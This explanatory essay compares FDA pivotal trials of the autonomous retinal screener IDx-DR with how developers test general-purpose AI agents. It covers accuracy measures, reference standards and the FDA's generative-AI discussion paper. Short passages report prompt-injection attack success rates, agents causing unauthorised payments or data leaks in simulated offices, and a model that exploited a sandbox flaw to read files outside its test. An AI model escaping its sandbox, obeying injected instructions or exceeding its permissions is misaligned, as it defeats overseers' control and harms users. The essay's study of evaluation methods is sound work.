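# What clinical pivotal trials of autonomous diagnostic systems teach about testing AI agents before release

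## Autonomous diagnosis, pivotal trials and the testing of AI agents

An autonomous diagnostic system is software that gives a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image or data. Few such systems are sold in the United States, and the best-documented ones look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, allowed them on the market, their makers ran pivotal trials, the main studies a regulator uses to decide whether a medical product can be sold. Developers of general-purpose AI agents, which write software, browse the web and operate computers for users, also test their products before release, but with newer methods and largely under rules they wrote themselves. The retinal trials show one established way to test a machine before people rely on it without a second opinion.

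### Diabetic retinopathy and the missed eye examination

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, after years of high blood sugar. The vessels bulge, leak and bleed. In the most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow. Fluid can also cause diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. Treatment works best early, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is serious. According to a 2026 review in the magazine Retinal Physician, about 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 24,000 people in the United States lose their vision to retinopathy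 each year.

The early signs show up in a photograph, so regular screening can catch the disease in time. But Abràmoff and colleagues report that less than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The more recent figure in Retinal Physician is under two thirds of US adults, with gaps by insurance, ethnicity and income. The usual examination requires a separate visit to an eye specialist, and the US has no national programme to invite people for screening. England's programme photographed 2.2 million people in 2017–18, about 83% of those it invited, and up to three trained graders read each set of images. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. But such a programme needs many trained readers. The world has some 233,000 ophthalmologists, most of them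 in rich countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live elsewhere.

Autonomous software allows the examination to take place in the family doctor's office. The first of these systems was IDx-DR, which its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells as LumineticsCore. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough, and a second checks them for lesions typical of diabetic retinopathy and returns a result within seconds. Based on the result, the doctor refers the patient or advises a repeat test later, and nobody at the clinic has to read the photographs. Retinal Physician reports that in one randomised trial among young people with diabetes, every participant offered on-the-spot autonomous screening completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received an ordinary referral.

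Many other medical AI systems only assist. In the UK studies of retinal software, for example, human graders checked every case the program flagged and a sample of those it cleared, so they had a chance to catch some of its errors. When an autonomous system misses a case, the patient goes home with a negative result, and the next chance to find the disease may be a year away. Its accuracy therefore has to be known before it goes on sale.

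### The measures of accuracy

The retinal systems screen for "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, the degree of damage at which they refer a patient to a specialist. A trial scores them against a reference standard, the best available determination of whether a patient has that degree of damage. In the IDx-DR trial, expert readers at a specialised centre set this standard by grading separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. The counts below come from Abràmoff and colleagues.

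| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software clears the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. Each is calculated within one column of the table, and the columns group people by whether they actually have the disease.

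A patient with a result in hand wants to know how likely it is to be right. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 173 of 238, or 72.7%, so more than a quarter of the referrals were false alarms. Negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are free of the disease, is 556 of 581, or 95.7%. Both figures appear in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online copy of the FDA's summary of its decision.

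Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease. In the table it is 198 of 819, or 24.2% (the published paper prints 23.8%). The relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic uses the same software on 1,000 patients, of whom only 10% have the disease. It will flag about 87 of the 100 who are ill and about 94 of the 900 who are not, so the positive predictive value falls to 48%. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the people tested.

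Every such figure is also an estimate from a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the range the same way each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. The IDx-DR trial reported an interval of 81.8% to 91.2% for sensitivity and 88.3% to 92.7% for specificity. The second range is less than half as wide, mainly because the trial had 621 people without the disease and only 198 with it. When a condition is rarer, a trial of the same size includes fewer people who have it, so its estimate of how often the test misses the condition is less precise.

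### Pivotal trials and the routes to market

Development is supposed to be over before a pivotal trial starts. By then, the maker has stated what the product is for and fixed the endpoints, the measurements that determine success or failure. The product is locked so that nobody can change it during the trial or before the final analysis.

The IDx-DR trial ran from January to July 2017 at 10 US primary care practices and was funded by the maker, then named IDx. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, of whom 892 completed all procedures and 819 were fully analysable. Of the other 73, 40 lacked a complete reference grading, and the software returned "insufficient quality" for 33. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% after statistical modelling, which corrected the specificity for the trial's deliberate recruitment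 of higher-risk patients. Both figures exceeded targets that the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand. Imageability, the share of participants with a usable reference grading for whom the system returned a disease result, was 96.1%. On 11 April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the route to market depends on the class and on what is already for sale. A maker whose device closely resembles a legal one can use the 510(k) route, which takes its name from a section of US law. It must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, the predicate. IDx-DR had no predicate. Its maker used the De Novo route, which exists for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and filed in January 2018, three months before the decision. (The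 riskiest devices, in Class III, generally need a third and more demanding procedure, premarket approval.)

A De Novo decision also sets requirements for later devices of the same type. With IDx-DR, the FDA created a new Class II category, "retinal diagnostic software device". According to the summary in Innolitics, a maker in this category must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals, and test performance under the expected conditions of use. It must also train operators and have a protocol that defines which software changes are significant. For IDx-DR, such a change requires a 510(k) submission. Later systems could cite IDx-DR as their predicate, and Eyenuk, with EyeArt in 2020, and AEYE Health, with AEYE-DS, have followed by the 510(k) route.

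In Europe, a device needs a CE mark rather than approval from a central agency like the FDA. With the mark, the maker declares that the device meets European Union law on safety and performance. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is a certification organisation designated by a national authority, first examines the maker's evidence. A buyer can learn little about a device's accuracy from the mark alone. Retinal Physician reports that when researchers ran eight CE-marked retinal systems on the same London screening records, individual systems wrongly flagged from 4.3% to 61.4% of the encounters with no visible retinopathy.

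### How developers test general-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many kinds of multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code environment. The model receives an instruction and produces an action, such as a search or a command. Software executes the action and returns the result, and the model then produces its next action. This cycle can continue for hours. Engineers use the term "harness" for the instructions, tools, permissions and software through which the model acts.

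Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a wide range of results from prerelease testing, including large software migrations, three working electronic devices designed from scratch, and a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. The two names refer to one underlying model, which is available to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and to approved organisations as Mythos, with looser ones.

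As of late 2026, the developer decides when such a model is ready. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act require the largest developers to assess and document serious risks, but neither makes them get a regulator's approval before release. The main public record is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and model welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

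Much of a system card consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The model repairs a piece of software or fills in a form, and a program or a grader marks the attempt. These results are the closest equivalent to the retinal table. Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two of its older tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models had saturated them. Published scores can also change. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's results on a set of health questions because it found that it had misconfigured the test.

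In red-teaming, human or automated testers deliberately attack a model. They try to talk it into giving dangerous help (a jailbreak), or plant instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it (a prompt injection). Gray Swan, an outside security company, tried 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for OpenAI's previous model. The figure depends heavily on the attacker's persistence and skill. The eye trials did not need a measure like this because no one was trying to fool the software.

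Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Developers define thresholds in words, then collect evidence on whether a model passes them. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for instance, is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Its evidence includes ratings by specialists who tried to plan an attack with the model's help, and automated laboratory-planning tasks on which it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such tasks, but those scores alone did not establish whether it passed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model does, and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

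Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, thinks most such decisions are right but objects to how developers reach them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition, without making clear what higher number would have crossed its second biological threshold. This criticism is fair, and the IDx-DR trial differs in this respect because readers can check its result against its target.

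Crossing a threshold can still affect how a model is released. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI announced that the most advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a group of testers.

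Developers also test how agents behave when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, and deliberately gave them ambiguous instructions. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Only the instructions changed between each model's two rates, so a test result applies to a model together with its harness.

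Outside testers, such as the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, provide some check. METR's summaries show that its role is modest. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that same month primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background on earlier models. For the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR worked without payment, wrote the first draft of the summary, and let Anthropic review and edit the text before signing off on it.

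Testing an AI agent requires enough hard tasks, as well as time and access. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. It would have needed more hard tasks than it had ready. The IDx-DR trial could not have this problem, because no system can do better than detecting every case of the disease.

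IDx-DR returns one of three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient quality. Each patient either has the disease or does not, so there are six possible combinations, and a trial can count the people in each. An agent with a browser, a password and a few hours to work may take any of countless actions. Testers can name some bad outcomes in advance, as OpenAI did with seven kinds in its simulated offices. But OpenAI cautions that a model with no observed failures in such tests may still break restrictions in other settings. The agent may also do something that nobody listed. Anthropic reports that while an outside partner was testing Claude Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the test.

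## Stating what the system is for

Before a maker can plan a pivotal trial, it has to write down what the product is for, in a statement the FDA calls the indications for use. Under the indications for IDx-DR, which Innolitics reproduces, health care providers may use the software to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not previously with retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. Under the label, the device is also meant for primary care clinics and for stable patients without visual symptoms.

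Every limit in the claim settled something about the trial.

| Limit in the claim | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Adults with diagnosed diabetes | Whom to recruit: people aged 22 or over who met published criteria, such as a fasting blood glucose of at least 126 mg/dL |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, no symptoms | Whom to leave out: patients whose disease a doctor had already found |
| More than mild retinopathy | Where "yes" begins: level 35 on a standard severity scale, or macular oedema |
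| Topcon NW400 camera | Which images the software would receive |
| Primary care clinics | Who would take the photographs: clinic staff who had never photographed an eye |

The limits define a group of people the trial could sample and a question that has a right answer for each of them. Without the limits, the sensitivity figure of 87.4% would have no clear meaning. If IDx had claimed that its software worked with any retinal camera, it would have needed to test many cameras or show that the differences between them did not matter. If it had claimed to find "eye problems", the expert readers would have had no agreed way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

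The warnings cover uses outside the claim and what to do after each result. Clinics must not submit blurred images, scanned photographs or pictures of other tissue, and must not use the software to screen for diabetes itself. After a positive result, the clinic should refer the patient immediately. After a negative one, it should strongly encourage the patient to be tested again at a suitable time. If the software returns no result, the clinic should retest or refer at once, because a patient whose dilated eyes still give no usable image may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract.

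Under the FDA's requirements for later retinal devices, called special controls, the maker must describe its algorithm and state the minimum specifications for the camera, in addition to providing the accuracy figures and the protocol for software changes. It must measure how much the results vary with the person taking the pictures and with the equipment, and test whether its training programme works. It cannot treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. A person's two eyes tend to resemble each other, so counting them as two patients would make the confidence intervals too narrow. The label must warn against screening for other diseases and describe the patients and clinics in the trial, so that a buyer can compare them with its own.

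These devices do so little that the FDA lists only three risks to health for the whole class. A false positive can lead to unnecessary procedures, a false negative can delay treatment, and an operator can fail to take usable pictures.

### Diseases outside the claim

Patients can have eye diseases other than the one a system is meant to detect. In the IDx-DR trial, six participants had enlarged optic discs, a finding that can call for a glaucoma check. Another 13 had atrophy of the retinal pigment or drusen, yellow deposits under the retina often linked to age-related macular degeneration. The software flagged none of these findings because it does not look for other diseases.

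The software made no error under the terms of its claim, because a patient with drusen and healthy blood vessels counts as a correct negative and raises the specificity. But an eye specialist looking at the same patients would probably have mentioned the 19 findings that the software did not report, which are not many fewer than the 25 cases of retinopathy it missed.

The FDA's warnings for IDx-DR state that the device does not screen for glaucoma and that people with diabetes should see an eye-care provider for that. When the agency weighed benefits against risks, it relied on ordinary eye appointments to find other conditions and to catch some of the retinopathy that the software misses. This is the weakest part of its reasoning. The device exists because so many patients skip those appointments, and a negative result may make a patient feel even less need to go.

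A broader claim would still have been hard to support, because IDx would have needed a reference standard and enough cases for every additional disease. Six enlarged discs are far too few, because even if the software had detected all six, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would have been about 54%. Many of these patients would also probably have had no examination at all without the narrow one.

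### A claim for one task and one set of permissions

General-purpose agents come without indications for use, and the customer decides what to use them for. A developer could make one of three kinds of testable claim: that the agent performs a specified task with specified permissions, that it is competent in general, or only that it does not pose certain dangers.

The first is closest to the IDx-DR indication. Suppose a company claims that its agent matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders in one accounting program, can pay up to $500 without approval, and has no access to email. A tester can draw a sample of real invoices, establish the correct payment for each, and count the mistakes. Like the camera restriction, the permissions exclude inputs and actions that nobody has tested. They also belong in the claim because an agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its model,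 as OpenAI's simulated offices showed.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits. The FDA cleared the product in December 2025 through the 510(k) route. A language model conducts the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath and a clinician supervising. In September 2026, however, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as generative. Neither describes an authorised product in which a language model makes medical decisions by itself.

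One difficulty with making narrow claims about a language model is keeping the product within them. IDx-DR's design limits it to analysing retinal images. An invoice agent, however, will read whatever text an invoice contains, including instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Staying within scope is therefore part of the agent's behaviour, and testers have to measure it.

The other difficulty is the number of claims, because the maker of a model that people use for thousands of purposes cannot run a trial for each one. Most of the testing would fall to the companies that build specific products on the model, as it does in medicine. A person who opens a general agent and gives it a password would have no tested claim to rely on. A per-task trial would also have the same problem as with the drusen. If the scoring covers only payments, an agent that pays every invoice correctly but deletes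 a supplier's records along the way would get full marks.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is the most detailed official attempt to go beyond single tasks. It is a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing policy or setting expectations for evidence, and it leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses.

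Software evaluators have traditionally run extensive tests on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, much as the IDx-DR trial did with patients. The agency starts from the problem that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to open-ended requests, may have a range of inputs and outputs "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

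To decide how much evidence a device needs, the FDA considers a grid with two axes. The first is how independently a software function acts, ranging from information that directs nobody, such as a heart disease risk score, through advice that pushes the user towards an action and action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks higher on this axis than advice on a cream for poison ivy, although both are only information. Among autonomous actions, ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke ranks higher than prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection.

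The grid helps to describe IDx-DR, even though the system is not generative. IDx-DR makes a diagnosis autonomously, but its output serves as advice because a person still has to refer the patient. Many general-purpose agents are further along the grid's first axis because they make payments or delete files themselves.

The FDA would place a function on the grid according to its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not make it less directive. A conversation may also begin with general information and drift towards instructions, so testers would have to examine whole, realistic conversations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether the same function carries more risk when used by patients, who may be less able than professionals to recognise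 a bad answer.

Makers cannot yet use the grid. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each region would require, how the regions relate to the three existing device classes, or which functions count as medical devices.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence, loosely modelled on how medicine evaluates doctors. The first of its two stages before a product goes on sale is benchmarking, which means running the device through standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, from which a maker would choose according to the device's purpose and risk.

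| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating in time; staying within scope under pressure or manipulation; expressing uncertainty and deferring to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge of current guidelines; gathering and analysing information; calculating doses and converting units; communicating clearly |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations; performance across groups of patients |
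| Agentic conduct (agents only) | Planning within safe limits; noticing when a tool fails; pausing for a human check before an irreversible action |

Several of these tests penalise too much caution as well as too little. A device that sends every patient to the emergency department does harm, and a device fails the test of scope if it refuses legitimate requests or goes outside its scope.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the device works with real patients or under realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour. A maker can run the device on past patient records, run it alongside a live clinic without using its output in care, test it with actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

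At both stages, evaluators would test the product as users will receive it, because the underlying model's score is unlikely to establish how the product performs. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), the result can change with the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieves, its guardrails, the clinic's workflow and the user interface. The equivalent for AI agents is testing a model together with its harness.

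The FDA is still asking how makers should choose endpoints and sample sizes, and what standard a device should have to match. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two very different candidates: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice". WSGR notes a third possibility, the care a patient would get without the device, which may be a long wait or nothing. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with predetermined change control plans as one way to handle updates.

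Most device makers will build on a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Google, and may know little about how it was trained or when it will change. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in health care. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but each would still have to show that its own device works. Developers have little reason to volunteer, however, and the FDA asks what would make such files useful.

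The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra testing or oversight because they take multi-step actions autonomously, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. It does not suggest separate rules for them. Some agents in health care, such as those that handle paperwork, may not be medical devices.

### Licensing software like a clinician

The competency approach borrows from a proposal to license medical AI much as states license doctors. Its supporters argue that nobody tests a doctor on every possible case. Medical schools and boards test a sample of knowledge and skill, supervisors watch the new doctor at work, and periodic checks follow. An AI system that accepts any question could be assessed the same way. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, a post from a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the argument to a 2025 article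 by Eric Bressman. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have since endorsed it. They think licensing matters most for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised, a description that also fits general-purpose agents.

The analogy depends on whether performance on a sample of tasks predicts performance on the rest. For people it does so fairly well, because a doctor who can manage a complicated case of heart failure can almost certainly convert milligrams to grams. Language models are less consistent. In *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026), a Medscape article, an expert named McCoy speaks of their "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. An exam designed for people leaves out many tasks that no human candidate would get wrong, and a model may fail at exactly those tasks.

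A licence also attaches to someone who can answer for mistakes and lose the right to practise. Software can do neither, so a company or a clinician has to take responsibility. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, medical groups have told the FDA that they want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

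There is also a legal objection, because state boards license doctors while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worry about confusion between regulators. Utah has already entered the field with a pilot of autonomous prescription renewals. Doctors have not agreed on licensing such systems. A resolution before the American Medical Association in June, quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), called on the association to study licensing for autonomous clinical AI, while one delegate insisted that medicine must remain under physicians' oversight.

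The FDA had received more than 500 comments on its paper by early November, RAPS's *GenAI* reports, and their advice differed. The clearest defence of narrow claims was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on the deadline of 19 October, urges the FDA to drop the term general "competency" because it could suggest that a system has human-like ability. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions, such as gathering a patient's information or recognising when a case needs escalation. It also wants objective criteria for placing a device on the risk grid, and warns that sharp boundaries would tempt makers to design around the categories instead of the risks. The Chamber's members include device makers and model developers with an interest in lighter rules, but its point about tasks is sound.

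Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, the checks that device makers already perform. The harder question, which comes before these checks, is how to specify what a device should do when its outputs vary. A maker derives its pass marks from that specification, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for such a device.

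The two camps use different terms, but their positions are similar. Under the FDA's approach, the maker still states an intended use, picks benchmarks that fit it, and confirms performance in the setting where the device will work. The tests measure competence, but the maker's claim is limited to the intended use. A general-purpose agent with no stated use could be tested on the benchmarks, but there would be no particular setting in which to confirm the results, so a claim of general competence would mean no more than a list of benchmark scores.

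Formal rules may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue its main guidance documents until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. If that happens again, the first makers to bring generative devices through review will strongly influence which claims the FDA accepts.

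### Claiming only that certain dangers are absent

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already make a third kind of claim. When Anthropic or OpenAI assesses a model against a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, it checks whether the model poses a named danger, whatever customers use it for. This suits a product without a fixed purpose. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not keep to the intended use, so a claim about how well the model handles invoices offers no protection against that person.

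A claim that an agent lacks a particular danger can be testable if the developer defines the danger precisely and states how hard the testers tried to bring it out. But absence is difficult to establish. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which is a lot for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day. Even this calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use, and an attacker will look for cases unlike those tested.

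Evidence that a product is safe doesn't show that it works. A retinal test that flagged every patient would miss no disease but would be useless, so the IDx-DR trial needed targets for both sensitivity and specificity. An agent that refused every request would likewise pass any test that scored only harmful actions. The FDA asks medical device makers to show that their products are both safe and effective. The thresholds for general-purpose models cover part of the safety requirement, but a company that wants an agent to pay its invoices still has to find out how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

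## Deciding what counts as the right answer

To count an agent's wrong payments, a tester has to know what the right payments were. Diagnostic trials get the right answers from a reference standard. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), this standard has to divide patients into those with the condition and those without it, without using the new test's result. If a maker compares its product with a weaker standard, the FDA recommends reporting "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

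### The reading centre in the IDx-DR trial

An ordinary eye examination would have been a poor standard for IDx-DR. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes directly and found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a formal grading of photographs would find. IDx therefore used the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades retinal images for large clinical trials. The procedure went as follows:

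1. After clinic staff had finished with the IDx-DR camera, a photographer with a certificate from the reading centre dilated the participant's pupils, unless they were already dilated.
2. The photographer took four stereo pairs of pictures of each eye. Stereo pictures show depth, so a reader can see where the retina is swollen. They covered more than twice the area that the software's pictures did.
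3. The photographer also made an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to produce cross-sections of the retina and measure its thickness.
4. Three experienced readers graded the photographs on a published severity scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, and the majority decided.
5. Readers checked the scans for swelling at the centre of the macula, which they defined as an average thickness above 300 micrometres in a circle one millimetre wide.

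The readers assessed the photographs and the scans without knowing the software's results or the results from the other type of image. The worse eye determined the participant's result. IDx-DR had only flat photographs, taken by staff with four hours of training.

The scans showed central swelling in 19 participants, only 6 of whom the centre's readers had identified from the photographs. The software flagged 16 of the 19, but this does not prove that it detected the swelling. Its result covers the whole patient, so it may have responded to bleeding or other damage.

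The trial's main analysis used the photographs alone as the reference standard. When the researchers added the scans to the standard, sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 85.9% and specificity stayed at 90.7%. They also calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all 40 participants whose reference gradings were missing.

### Why the standard needs more information than the system

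Having experts read the same pictures as the software would have been cheaper. But both would have missed a lesion outside the frame, and the trial would have counted the software's miss as a correct negative.

A later trial measured how much the reference answer depends on the images graders see. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the software for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. The Wisconsin centre graded the eyes twice, once from stereo photographs and scans and once from the handheld pictures alone.

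| What the trial scored | Standard | Sensitivity per eye | Specificity per eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Experts reading the same handheld pictures | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| Software | Stereo photographs and scans | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Experts reading the handheld pictures | Stereo photographs and scans | 67.2% | 99.8% |

The first two rows describe the same software and the same pictures. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly because the damage lay outside the picture. The experts who read the handheld pictures missed the same 14, so a trial that used their readings as the right answer would have counted none of these misses as errors. An almost identical version of the original IDx-DR also reached 97% in a laboratory study where experts graded the same images as the software.

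### How errors in the standard change the score

Even a strong standard makes some mistakes. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and that a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The reference has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, and its errors are independent of the test's. The sensitivity that the trial reports is then:

apparent sensitivity = [P × Se × Se_R + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − Sp_R)] ÷ [P × Se_R + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp_R)]

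P is the prevalence, Se and Sp are the test's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R are those of the reference. The top line is the share of all patients who are positive on both the test and the reference, and the bottom line is the share who are positive on the reference.

In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. The reference standard labels 206 patients as ill, of whom 190 are ill and 16 are healthy. The test flags 95% of the 190 and 5% of the 16, or about 181 people. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 181 ÷ 206, or 88%, seven points below its true sensitivity of 95%. Even a perfect test would score 92% in this trial and miss a target of 95%.

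The problem gets worse when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, false positives make up more than a quarter of the patients the reference labels as ill, and the system's apparent sensitivity drops to 69%. This matters for agents because testers often look for rare failures.

Errors that the test shares with the reference inflate its score. If the test misses exactly the 10 ill patients whom the reference misses, and its false alarms include the reference's 16 false alarms, its apparent sensitivity is 100%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) reports simulations in which the size and direction of the distortion depended on the prevalence and on the kind of errors in the reference. A larger trial narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the distortion.

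Researchers can correct for a flawed reference if they know its error rates. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas for doing so. But measuring those rates usually requires a better reference for at least some of the patients.

### Answer keys for agents

The closest equivalent to a reading centre for an agent is a program that checks the end state, such as whether the right payment went out or whether repaired software passes its tests. The program does not need to interpret anything, and it returns the same result every time. But a person has to write the check, and recent audits have found that many checks are wrong.

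OpenAI abandoned the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but withdrew the recommendation in July. Each SWE-Bench Pro task requires an agent to add a feature to existing software and pass tests it has not seen. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

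Some of the tests required details that were missing from the instructions, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI says many of these faults arose because programmers originally wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have done so with a sound solution, an incomplete one that the tests didn't catch, or a lucky guess at an unstated requirement.

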